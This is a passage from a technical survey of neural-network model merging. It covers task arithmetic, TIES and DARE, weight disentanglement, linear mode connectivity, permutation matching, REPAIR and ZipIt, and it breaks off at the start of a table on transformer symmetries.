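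All these experiments used models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint, as Ilharco and colleagues acknowledged. The experiments therefore show what task vectors can do when models share an initialization, but not whether sharing one is necessary. This condition was easy to meet in practice, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted more than 3,000 models fine-tuned from the same BERT checkpoint.

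### Language models with and without a shared seed phase

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Branch-Train-Merge*, a method for training large language models without constant communication between all the processors. A single "seed" model first trains on a mixed collection of text. The engineer then copies it and trains each copy separately to be an expert in one domain, such as court opinions. The experts can then either run side by side with their outputs combined, or be merged into one model by averaging their weights.

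Li and colleagues also trained experts without a seed phase to test whether it mattered. These experts started from identical random weights and trained on their separate domains from the first step. The total number of training steps was the same in every case, and the seeded experts in the table spent half of them in the seed phase. The table lists perplexities on the eight training domains for experts with 125 million and 350 million weights.

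| Method | 125M | 350M |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all domains | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| Seeded experts, outputs combined | 17.2 | 14.7 |
| Seeded experts, weights averaged | 18.0 | 15.1 |
| Unseeded experts, outputs combined | 18.2 | 15.3 |
| Unseeded experts, weights averaged | thousands | thousands |

The unseeded experts were good models, since combining their outputs beat the single model trained on all the data, but averaging their weights failed. Starting from identical random weights was therefore not enough to make averaging work for these language models, as it had not been for most of the image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues tested.

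The unseeded experts also trained apart for twice as long, which weakens the comparison because the extra time could explain the result. Frankle and colleagues had ruled out that explanation for two image networks, but Li and colleagues did not run an equivalent check or try experts that started from different random weights.

Even seeded experts averaged well only under some conditions. The averages in the table weight each expert by how likely the text is to come from its domain. With equal weights, perplexity was 47.4 for the smaller experts and 19.9 for the larger ones, worse than for the single model trained on everything. At the smaller size, even the weighted average only matched the most relevant expert on its own. Averaging worked best when the seed phase was about 60 to 70 percent of training.

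The choice of seed data mattered less than one might expect, at least when the experts' outputs were combined. Experts seeded only on JavaScript code still did slightly better than the single model, with a perplexity of 22.0 compared with 22.7 across familiar and unfamiliar domains. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), a successor method, also copies a pretrained seed model. It averages the experts' attention layers, which relate a text's tokens to each other, but keeps their feed-forward layers separate and trains the combined model further.

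### Repairs for conflicting changes

Adding task vectors together works less well as their number grows. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) traced much of the loss to two causes. The first is that small, redundant changes dilute the important ones when several models are averaged. Most of the changes that fine-tuning makes are redundant, since keeping only the largest 20 percent of each task vector left performance about the same. The second is that fine-tuning can push the same weight up in one model and down in another, so the changes partly cancel.

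TIES fixes both problems in three steps. It sets the small changes in each task vector to zero, calculates whether the total increase or total decrease is larger for each weight, and averages only the remaining changes in that direction. For example, if three models changed a weight by 0.6, −0.4 and 0.01, the plain average is 0.07. TIES drops the 0.01 and, because 0.6 is larger than 0.4, keeps only the positive change of 0.6. It then adds the scaled result to the common checkpoint.

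On the eight image tasks with a small CLIP model, TIES scored 73.6 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for task arithmetic and 65.8 percent for plain averaging. The separate fine-tuned models averaged 90.5 percent, so most of the gap remained. On eleven language tasks, TIES scored 66.4 percent. When it used the directions from a model trained on all eleven tasks at once, its score rose to 72.0 percent, close to that model's own 73.1 percent. Choosing the right directions was therefore a large part of the problem, though a model trained on all the tasks would not be available in practice.

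*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which removes redundant changes from a task vector at random. It sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, about one change in ten remains and becomes ten times as large, so the expected total effect on each unit's input stays the same. Many fine-tuned language models kept their abilities at p = 0.9, and a 70-billion-weight mathematics model did so even at p = 0.99. The thinned-out task vectors overlap less when added together, but the benefit for merging was uneven. When Yu and colleagues merged three 13-billion-weight models by task arithmetic, DARE raised the score on one programming test from 18.3 to 23.2 percent but lowered it on a mathematics test from 58.5 to 56.5 percent.

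Both methods start by subtracting a common checkpoint. Yadav and colleagues list the reliance on a common initialization and architecture among the limitations of merging. Yu and colleagues tested a different checkpoint with WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model fine-tuned from Code Llama. Code Llama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. When the researchers computed WizardCoder's changes relative to Llama 2 instead of Code Llama and dropped only 10 percent of them, its scores on two programming tests fell from 63.4 and 55.4 percent to zero.

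Llama 2 is also an ancestor of WizardCoder, but a more distant one than Code Llama. Most of WizardCoder's parameters differed from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but they often differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Yu and colleagues conclude that DARE works only when these differences are small. As in the wrong-ancestor example above, the method returns WizardCoder unchanged from either ancestor if it drops nothing, and the damage appears once it discards part of the difference. To merge such a model safely, an engineer needs to know the exact checkpoint it was fine-tuned from, not just its model family.

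### Merging in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on these methods. *SMAT* (2026) puts soups, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE into one formula that weights each model's changes, drops some of them, and adds the sum to a shared pretrained checkpoint. It also introduces a way to prepare models for merging while they train. *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) takes a similar approach, adding a penalty during fine-tuning to shape the task vectors. The penalty raised the accuracy of plain task arithmetic from 70.3 to 82.2 percent with the small CLIP model on the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues used.

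Some recent work combines merging with distillation. In *USA* (2026), language agents for different domains start from one checkpoint, and each learns from its own teacher before weighted task arithmetic merges them. *No Task Vector Is an Island* (2026) studies task vectors from distillation in the SmolLM3 and Qwen language models, and merges only models that share a starting checkpoint. Other work applies merging to guardrails, which are models that screen text for harmful content. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) merges several guardrails with TIES, DARE and other methods. Outside language, *Bus-Conditioned Zero-Shot Trajectory Generation via Task Arithmetic* (2026) uses task vectors to generate movement trajectories.

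The choice of method may matter less for large models. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) found that plain averaging, task arithmetic and more elaborate methods performed about equally well on 64-billion-weight versions of Google's PaLM 2 language model that had already learned to follow instructions. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are easier to merge. When the researchers merged nine experts, the average loss fell from 0.739 for models with half a billion weights to 0.430 for models with 32 billion. Part of that drop is expected because larger models usually have a lower loss even without merging. Stronger evidence is that the larger models needed fewer experts to come close to the lowest loss that merging could reach at their size.

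## Why descendants of one checkpoint combine, and when they do not

Model soups and task arithmetic worked in practice before anyone had a good explanation for them. The simplest explanation, which is only partly right, is that fine-tuning changes a pretrained network so little that the effects of separate changes roughly add up. Tests on real networks show that this leaves out much of what makes merging work. Some models with a common ancestor also fail to merge.

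### Small changes around a checkpoint

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ for an input x, let θ₀ be the pretrained weights, and let τ be a task vector. If τ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the fine-tuned network:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. The product τᵀ∇f multiplies each weight's change by that rate and adds up the results. For two task vectors, the same expansion gives

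f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ_Aᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) + τ_Bᵀ∇f(x; θ₀).

Adding both vectors therefore changes the output by the sum of their separate effects. Likewise, subtracting a vector reverses its effect, and averaging two models' weights averages their outputs. The common checkpoint matters because the expansion uses rates of change at θ₀. A network with a different ancestor has different rates and is usually too far from θ₀ for the expansion to be accurate.

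The expansion leaves out curvature, which is how the rates change as the weights move. The largest omitted term involving both tasks is τ_AᵀHτ_B, where H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives at θ₀.

A single rectified unit shows how this term behaves. With hidden and output weights of 1, the unit outputs 3 for x = 3. If task A raises the hidden weight to 1.1 and task B raises the output weight to 1.1, each change alone gives 3.3. The expansion therefore predicts 3.6 for both together, while the true output is 1.1 × 1.1 × 3 = 3.63. If each task doubles its weight instead, the prediction is 9 and the true output is 12. Making the changes ten times as large increases the error a hundredfold, from 0.03 to 3.

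Song and Zheng give a similar argument for the loss. For two models θ₁ and θ₂ fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, their merging error bound is

L(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (M/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where L is the loss and M is a limit on how quickly its slope can change. They assume that such a limit exists and that both models have finished training, so that the slope at each is close to zero. The bound in fact needs only the first assumption. It doesn't need the common checkpoint either, which helps only by keeping the two models close together.

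However, the bound is a poor guide to which models will merge. For Neyshabur and colleagues' chest X-ray networks, it is only 1.6 times looser for those trained from random weights than for those that were fine-tuned, assuming M is the same. Yet only the networks trained from random weights had a barrier between them. The bound is also only an upper limit, so two networks can be far apart without a barrier between them.

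### Weight disentanglement

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested the small-change account. They fine-tuned CLIP on the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues had used, then replaced each fine-tuned network with its first-order expansion around the checkpoint, keeping the same task vectors. Accuracy on single tasks fell clearly at every model size, so fine-tuning had moved the weights outside the region where the expansion approximates the network well.

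To test whether the curvature that the expansion omits matters for merging, the researchers repeated the task arithmetic with the expanded networks. The table shows results for a small CLIP model. The second column gives accuracy after adding all eight vectors, and the third gives that accuracy relative to the separate models. The last column gives accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector, where lower is better.

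| Network | Eight vectors added | Relative to separate models | One vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP, unedited | 48.4% | – | 48.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned network | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Its first-order expansion | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Expansion fine-tuned directly | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

Adding the vectors without the curvature lowered accuracy by 14 points, so the small-change account can't fully explain why task arithmetic works. But the expanded networks kept more of their single-task accuracy and forgot subtracted tasks more thoroughly. Curvature improved each model's performance on its own task but also caused some of the interference between tasks. Fine-tuning the expansion directly, as in the last row, avoided most of this trade-off. Its advantage shrank with model size, to 3.4 points for the largest CLIP model (88.5 percent compared with 85.1 percent).

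Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic requires a different property, which they call weight disentanglement. A network has this property for a set of task vectors τ_t if

f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_t τ_t) = Σ g_t(x; α_t τ_t) + g₀(x),

where g_t is zero for every input outside task t, and g₀ is zero for every input that belongs to one of the tasks. An input from task A then depends only on task A's vector, however much of the other vectors the engineer adds. The functions g_t don't have to be linear, but the tasks must have separate inputs.

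The network that computes |x| meets this condition near its checkpoint. Its hidden weights are (1, −1), and the vector for task A, which concerns positive inputs, is (1, 0). Adding or subtracting this vector once affects only positive inputs. Subtracting it twice gives (−1, −1), which makes the first unit respond to negative inputs and raises the output for x = −3 from 3 to 6.

CLIP behaved in much the same way. To measure interference, the researchers counted how often adding a second task's vector changed the model's predictions on the first task's images, and vice versa. Few predictions changed near the checkpoint, but many more did once the scaling coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the common experience that task vectors work best with a coefficient below 1.

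In the first-order expansion, the effects of two task vectors add exactly, but they can still interfere. For them not to, τ_Bᵀ∇f(x; θ₀) must be close to zero whenever x comes from task A. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for this using the neural tangent kernel,

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x′; θ₀),

which measures how far a training step on input x′ would change the output for x. They broke the kernel down into its basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, for a model trained on satellite images. The patterns that the model used were much stronger on satellite images than on photographs of cars. Training on one kind of image would therefore have had little effect on the other.

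The researchers also tested whether this separation comes from pretraining or is present in any network. They started from one set of random weights and trained a separate copy on each of the eight tasks. The small network averaged 48.5 percent on single tasks, but adding all eight task vectors gave 5.5 percent, close to the untrained network's 5.3 percent. First-order expansions around the same random weights fell from 27.8 to 3.8 percent. Because the effects of weight changes add exactly in a first-order expansion, that failure must come from interference between the tasks, not curvature.

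All these copies started from identical weights, yet their task vectors were useless when combined. This is strong evidence that task arithmetic needs something from pretraining besides identical starting weights. However, the comparison is imperfect because the networks trained from random weights were far less accurate than fine-tuned CLIP models and probably moved further from their starting weights, which could have contributed to the interference.

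Weight disentanglement also doesn't explain where the separation comes from. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues show that it is equivalent to task arithmetic working, so it describes success more than it explains it. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) raises this objection and identifies a property that is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors perpendicular to each other. Because this property is hard to enforce directly, the paper's method, OrthoReg, encourages perpendicular weights during fine-tuning, which improved several versions of task arithmetic.

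### Averaged weights and averaged features

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked at what merging does inside a network. The features of a layer are the values that its units pass on to the next layer. For two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks, the researchers found that

f⁽ˡ⁾(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ α f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₁) + (1 − α) f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₂)

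at every layer l they examined, where f⁽ˡ⁾ stands for that layer's features. In other words, averaging the weights roughly averages the features. They call this cross-task linearity.

They tested it on small image classifiers they trained themselves, and on vision and text models released from the work on model soups and task arithmetic. For each input, they compared the merged model's features with the average of the original models' features. The directions were nearly the same, although the original models' features usually differed clearly from each other. The lengths also matched closely.

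A soup therefore behaves roughly like an ensemble that averages its members' features at every layer, not just their outputs. In task arithmetic, adding two task vectors mixes the features of two edited models. To check that such a mixture is useful, Zhou and colleagues averaged the features of two edited CLIP models partway through the network and passed the result to the remaining layers of the original CLIP. This hybrid could do both tasks, while hybrids that used only one edited model's features could do only one. In a similar test, they subtracted the features that fine-tuning had added, which removed a task and left accuracy on the pretraining task almost unchanged.

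Zhou and colleagues also derived a condition for cross-task linearity. For a single output, the gap between the two sides of the formula is at most

½ α(1 − α) λ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² + higher-order terms,

where λ limits the output's curvature at a reference point such as the checkpoint. At α = ½ the first term is (λ/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², the same form as Song and Zheng's bound. Merging should therefore work well when the function is nearly flat around the checkpoint and the models stay close to it. The proof doesn't explain why pretraining would lead to such a region.

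This seems to conflict with Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning isn't linear. Zhou and colleagues reply that they measured an approximate linearity in the original networks and never replaced a network with its linear expansion. They also describe cross-task linearity as a relaxed form of weight disentanglement. Their theorem splits the merged model's output into one part per task vector but doesn't require each part to vanish outside its own task. Cross-task linearity therefore explains why effects add, but not why they don't interfere. The theorem also relies on an unproven conjecture that the property carries over from one pair of models to the next, and Zhou and colleagues left a full study of large language models for later work.

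### Fine-tuned models in separate basins

Two models can come from the same checkpoint, do equally well on the same test and still have a barrier between them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found this in text classifiers fine-tuned from BERT. For one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they used 100 models from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). All 100 scored close to 84 percent on the standard test, and pairs of models gave the same answer to an average of 93 percent of the questions.

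A second test separated the models using pairs such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse", which have the same words but different meanings. Some models failed badly because they relied mainly on shared words to compare sentences. Others took sentence structure into account and did much better.

Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst models on this second test and measured the loss along the straight line between each pair. The loss rose little between two good models or two poor ones, but there was a barrier of higher loss between good models and poor ones. This barrier appeared even in the loss on the standard test, where the models had looked almost the same. The researchers found similar clusters among models that detect duplicate questions and models that judge grammar.

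To sort all the models into clusters, they used the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. It can detect a bump that the ordinary loss barrier misses when one endpoint has a much higher loss than the other. The clusters predicted performance on the second test better than the sharpness of each model's minimum did. The clusters also differed in their scores on the standard test, so the split didn't only reflect behaviour on unusual sentences.

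These models all started from BERT's pretrained weights, but each had a new final layer with its own random weights and saw the training data in a different order. Each model's seed set both its final layer and its data order, so the experiment can't show which of these differences led the models into separate basins. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found that the two groups' features differed mainly in BERT's later layers.

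Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, claim more generally that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if they have a loss barrier that reordering their hidden units can't remove. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. For example, a model that recognizes birds by their shape is dissimilar to one that relies on the background, because replacing the background should only break the second.

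They tested this with photographs from CIFAR-10. In one version of the data, each image had an added box whose position indicated the correct class. A network trained on these images relied on the box, while a network trained on the plain images ignored it. No straight low-loss path connected the two networks, even after they matched up the hidden units. Curved low-loss paths did connect them, but the networks along those paths didn't all use the same mechanism.

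A loss barrier that alignment can't remove is evidence that two models work differently. Song and Zheng report this claim the other way round, as showing that a low-loss straight path implies similar mechanisms, but the absence of a barrier doesn't prove that two models work the same way.

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can also keep its flaws. Fine-tuned models often stay linearly connected to their checkpoint, and Lubana and colleagues found that fine-tuning can fail to remove a reliance on misleading cues learned in pretraining. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, uses loss barriers to move a model towards a different mechanism. On several synthetic datasets, it reduced reliance on such cues more than other recent methods.

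Some models merge poorly with the checkpoint they were adapted from. In *MERGETUNE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) merged CLIP with versions of CLIP adapted to new tasks. One of these, CoOp, leaves CLIP's weights alone and trains only the prompt that describes each class. Over eleven datasets, CLIP and CoOp both scored 71.7 percent on a measure that combines accuracy on classes seen and not seen in training. Merging them scored 66.3 percent with TIES and 70.6 percent with DARE. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two solutions were too far apart. When they trained CoOp further so that it had low-loss paths to both CLIP and the original CoOp, its score rose to 77.2 percent.

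### What moves models out of the mergeable region

A high learning rate is the best-documented cause of failed merges, but a very low one is a problem too. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, traced both effects to the amount of randomness in training, which they estimate as

S = η / [B(1 − μ)].

Here η is the learning rate, B is the number of examples per training step, and μ is the momentum, which sets how much of each step carries over into the next. In the main experiments, they split copies off one training run, trained them separately and measured how much more accurate the average was than the individual copies.

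The gain from merging rose with S up to a point and then fell. This explains why a higher learning rate made merging less useful with 16 examples per step but more useful with 128 or 256. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the typical gain was 1.2 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.2 and 0.2 points at 0.01, although the individual networks were about equally accurate.

Merging helps little at low values of S because the copies stay almost identical. More randomness gives them more varied features, but too much leaves them incompatible or badly trained. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, also increased the gain from merging up to a point, but only in networks with normalization layers, where it keeps the effective learning rate from falling.

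A larger gain from merging doesn't always mean a better merged model. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images, the gain at a learning rate of 0.0001 was four times that at 0.000001. But the individual models were worse at the highest rate, and the best merged models came from 0.00003. That rate was also best for merging models fine-tuned on two different satellite datasets, where the merged model kept 85.9 percent of the separate models' accuracy with task arithmetic and 88.0 percent with TIES. Models trained at 0.0001 merged poorly with models trained at any other rate. These experiments used fairly small models, so the best learning rates may differ for large ones.

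The length of pretraining seems to matter more than the length of fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues pretrained small image networks for between 0 and 20 passes over the data. Cross-task linearity improved with longer pretraining, but varying fine-tuning over the same range had little effect. In Juneja and colleagues' experiments, however, longer fine-tuning sometimes moved models near the edge of the poorly generalizing cluster towards the better one, while models near the middle of a cluster became more firmly separated from the other. Longer fine-tuning may therefore do little harm to models that are still compatible, but widen a split that has already formed.

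Conflicts between tasks can ruin a merge even when the models come from one base model. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found combinations of language models whose performance dropped drastically with every merging method tested. These collapses correlated strongly with incompatible internal features, but hardly at all with conflicting changes to the weights. That may be why TIES, which was designed to repair conflicting weight changes, can't prevent these collapses.

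The similarity of two tasks doesn't reliably predict whether their models will merge well either. When Zhou and colleagues made two fine-tuning tasks more alike by mixing their data, cross-task linearity barely changed, but it improved when both tasks were made more like the pretraining task. *Will it Merge?* (2026) likewise found that a fine-tuned model merges more easily if the base model already did well on its fine-tuning data, and that very mergeable models stayed stable whichever models they were merged with. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) disputes that mergeability is a property of a single model, because it also depends on the partner and the merging method. The same measured property can even help with one method and hurt with another.

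Scale usually makes merging easier. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* compared 384 merges of PaLM 2 models with 1 to 64 billion weights, combining up to eight experts. Larger models merged better in every setting. Models fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned checkpoint always merged better than those fine-tuned from the plain pretrained one, and their advantage grew with the number of experts. One possible reason larger models merge better is that they are more weight-disentangled, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found in CLIP. With all eight task vectors added, a small CLIP model kept 76.5 percent of the separate models' accuracy, while the largest kept 88.8 percent.

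## Merging and task-vector transfer without a common ancestor, 2021 to 2026

Two models with a common ancestor have hidden units in matching positions and similar learned features. If merging requires only the matching positions, an algorithm that reorders the units of one independently trained network to match another's should make the two mergeable. Since 2021, such reordering has worked well for wide image classifiers trained on the same task, and more recently it has begun to work for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It works much less well for networks trained on different tasks.

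### The permutation conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that most networks found by ordinary training would lie in a single basin if their hidden units were put in the right order. In their precise version, training a wide enough architecture leads with high probability to a set of solutions in which, for any two networks, some reordering of one network's units brings the loss barrier between them close to zero.

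The conjecture covers only solutions that training actually reaches. Ainsworth and colleagues later constructed artificial solutions that no reordering could connect.

Entezari and colleagues first measured barriers without reordering, between networks trained from different random weights. The table gives some of these barriers in percentage points of training error.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
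|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 1,024 units | 1.7 | 48.6 | 79.7 |
| Two convolutional layers | 1.6 | 31.0 | 48.6 |
| VGG-16 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 99.0 |

The early straight-line experiments with MNIST left open whether they succeeded because the data was easy or because the networks were simple. Both mattered here, since a shallow network with almost no barrier on digits had a large one on photographs, and deep networks had a large one even on digits. Widening a shallow network first raised the barrier and then lowered it. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied two-layer networks mathematically and found a related pattern, called double descent, in the barrier that remains after reordering the neurons.

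Testing the conjecture directly requires searching for the right order of units, and a single layer of 16 units has about 20 trillion orders. Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing, a randomized search that sometimes accepts worse candidates early on to avoid getting stuck. The search removed the barrier for some shallow networks on MNIST but made no progress on VGG and ResNet.

They therefore added an indirect test. They copied one trained network and randomly reordered the units in each copy. These copies satisfy the conjecture by construction, because undoing the reordering removes the barrier. They then compared the copies with independently trained networks, using more than 3,000 trained networks in all. Barriers in the two groups were very similar across widths, depths and datasets, both before and after the search.

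The search also failed on the reordered copies of VGG and ResNet, for which a perfect solution was known to exist. Its failure on independent networks is therefore no evidence against the conjecture. But the similarity between the groups is only weak evidence for the conjecture in these deep networks, since accuracy can fall to the level of random guessing in both groups for different reasons.

Entezari and colleagues also proved a limited version of the conjecture for untrained networks with one hidden layer. For h hidden units and d inputs, some reordering of one random network brings the output of the interpolated network to within roughly

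h^(−1/(2d+4))

of the interpolated outputs, with high probability. To halve this bound, one must multiply the number of units by 2^(2d+4). That is 64 for a single input, but 2^1572 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The theorem gives a reason to expect width to help, but no guarantee for any network that anyone could build.

### Matching units by their weights

Ainsworth and colleagues found much faster ways to search for a good order. Their main method, weight matching, reorders network B to bring its weights as close as possible to those of network A. If W_ℓ is the weight matrix of layer ℓ, and P_ℓ reorders that layer's units, the method tries to maximize

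Σ ⟨W_ℓ(A), P_ℓ W_ℓ(B) P_ℓ₋₁ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two matrices and adds up the products. The inputs and outputs of the network keep their order. Reordering doesn't change the length of B's weight vector, so the largest sum also gives the smallest distance between the two networks. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all other layers fixed.
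3. Score every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B by how well their incoming and outgoing weights agree.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which standard algorithms do quickly, and reorder B's layer accordingly.
5. Repeat for the other layers until no order changes.
6. Average A with the reordered B.

This procedure finds the swap between the |x| network and its twin, because a pair of units with equal weights scores 2 and a pair with opposite hidden weights scores 0. For deeper networks, the result depends on where the search stops. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

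Two alternatives to weight matching are activation matching, which pairs units that respond alike to the same inputs, and a search for the order of units that directly minimizes the merged network's loss. The search gave the best results, but it was only slightly better than weight matching and took far more computation.

All three methods removed the barrier on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching produced the first zero-barrier line between independently trained ResNets, but only for networks much wider than usual. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67 percent compared with plain interpolation. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that wider networks would do better there too, but acknowledged that some symmetry other than reordering might separate narrow networks.

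*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that successfully matching two networks doesn't imply that many networks fit together. Existing evidence supports only "weak" connectivity, in which a network may need a different reordering of its neurons for each partner. "Strong" connectivity would require one reordering that works for all partners at once. The paper found that loss barriers among three networks shrank as width increased, a first sign that strong connectivity may be possible.

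Matching networks in pairs can give inconsistent results when there are more than two to average. If A is matched to B, B to C, and C back to A, the three steps together may not return A's units to their original places. Crisostomi's method, C²M³, prevents this by aligning all the networks to one shared space before averaging them.

### Variance collapse

Averages of deep networks often failed even when their units were well matched. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) traced much of the problem to what they call variance collapse. In the averaged network, unit values vary less across inputs than in the originals, and this loss of variation grows with depth. By the last layers of a 35-layer network, the values were nearly constant, so the network could hardly distinguish between inputs.

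The arithmetic for the first layer explains why. Let X₁ and X₂ be the values of two matched units before the nonlinear rule, with equal variance and correlation ρ. The unit in the averaged network computes (X₁ + X₂)/2, and its variance is

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ½(1 + ρ) Var(X₁).

If the units compute the same thing, ρ is 1 and the variance stays the same. Jordan and colleagues found that ρ was typically about 0.4 for matched units, which leaves 70 percent of the variance. If every layer lost 30 percent, less than 3 percent would remain after ten layers. The calculation isn't exact beyond the first layer, but the measured variance in the last layers of VGG and ResNet-50 fell by more than a factor of ten.

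REPAIR rescales and shifts each unit in the averaged network to give it the average mean and the average standard deviation of the two original units. In the first-layer example, this means multiplying by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. For deeper layers, the researchers run training examples through the averaged network to measure how much correction each unit needs. They can then fold the corrections into the weights, so the network's architecture doesn't change.

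The table shows the accuracy of the average of two matched networks, and the barrier that remained after the correction.

| Networks | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR | Remaining barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% | 1.5 points |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | under 1% | 56.5% | 20.1 points |
| Double-width ResNet-50, ImageNet | under 1% | 64.2% | 12.9 points |

Variance collapse also explains a contradiction in earlier results. In 2020, Singh and Jaggi reached only 77 percent accuracy at the midpoint with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, yet Ainsworth and colleagues later reported a zero barrier with a less flexible matching method. Jordan and colleagues found in the released code that Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced BatchNorm, the usual normalization layer, with LayerNorm. After training, BatchNorm applies fixed corrections, whereas LayerNorm rescales the values for each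 input, which may keep the loss of variance from building up.

In a test with ResNet-20s eight times the usual width, the average of two matched LayerNorm networks had 90.3 percent accuracy without REPAIR, compared with 32.3 percent for BatchNorm. REPAIR raised the BatchNorm average to 94.4 percent and the LayerNorm average to 93.2 percent. The zero barrier in the 2022 experiments therefore depended on an unusual architecture as well as on matching and width.

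If independently trained networks contained the same units in a different order, matched units would have a correlation close to 1. The correlation is 0.4, so networks without a common ancestor evidently learn features that only partly agree. REPAIR restores the strength of the averaged signal, but it can't make two different features the same.

### Merging networks trained on different tasks

Networks trained on different tasks are even less likely to contain the same features. Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023), in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training*, argued against matching their units one to one. If one network recognizes dogs and the other birds, a unit that detects beaks may have no counterpart in the dog network but a near-duplicate in the bird network.

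ZipIt therefore allows merging within a network as well as between networks. At each layer, it measures how strongly every pair of the 2n units, n from A and n from B, correlates on sample images. It then repeatedly averages the most correlated pair until n merged units remain. Suppose each network has two units in a layer, and both of A's units respond to fur while both of B's respond to feathers. One-to-one matching must average a fur unit with a feather unit twice, whereas ZipIt can merge the two fur units into one and the two feather units into another.

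The next layer still expects the original units, so ZipIt also builds a matrix that approximately undoes the merge. If M combines the 2n units into n, and U copies each merged unit back to the two places it came from, the merged weights are

W = M(A) W(A) U(A) + M(B) W(B) U(B),

where U comes from the layer before, and (A) and (B) mark the parts that belong to each network. If every pair has one unit from each network, the formula reduces to reordering and averaging.

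The networks can also stay separate in their later layers, where features become more specialized. This method, called partial zipping, produces a shared trunk with a separate branch for each task.

To test the method, Stoica and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random weights on separate halves of the classes in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or on separate sets of 200 ImageNet classes. The table shows the merged network's accuracy when it had to choose among all the classes either original network had learned.

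| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two networks alone | 48.4% | 41.6% | 37.2% |
| Plain average | 43.0% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Weight matching | 46.2% | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Activation matching | 58.4% | 42.8% | 8.6% |
| ZipIt, all layers | 79.1% | 54.9% | 8.6% |
| ZipIt, early layers only | 83.8% | 70.2% | 60.9% |
| Both networks run separately | 87.4% | 73.5% | 63.3% |

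Weight matching never beat the better of the two original networks. Merging units within each network helped a lot on CIFAR but not on ImageNet, where the networks seem to have had few duplicate units. The good ImageNet result came from merging only 10 of 50 layers, which still takes 90 percent of the computation needed to run both networks. Merging 22 layers reduced the computation to 78 percent but lowered accuracy to 55.8 percent.

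The CIFAR networks also weren't fully independent. Stoica and colleagues trained both to produce CLIP's text representations of the class names so that they would share an output space. Their final layers therefore had common coordinates before any matching began.

### The extra symmetries of transformers

Reordering units is not enough to align independently trained transformers, because some of their parts can change in many other ways without affecting the output, and training runs can differ in all of them. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, classified these symmetries and developed ways to align models that differ by them.

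| Part of the transformer | Changes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
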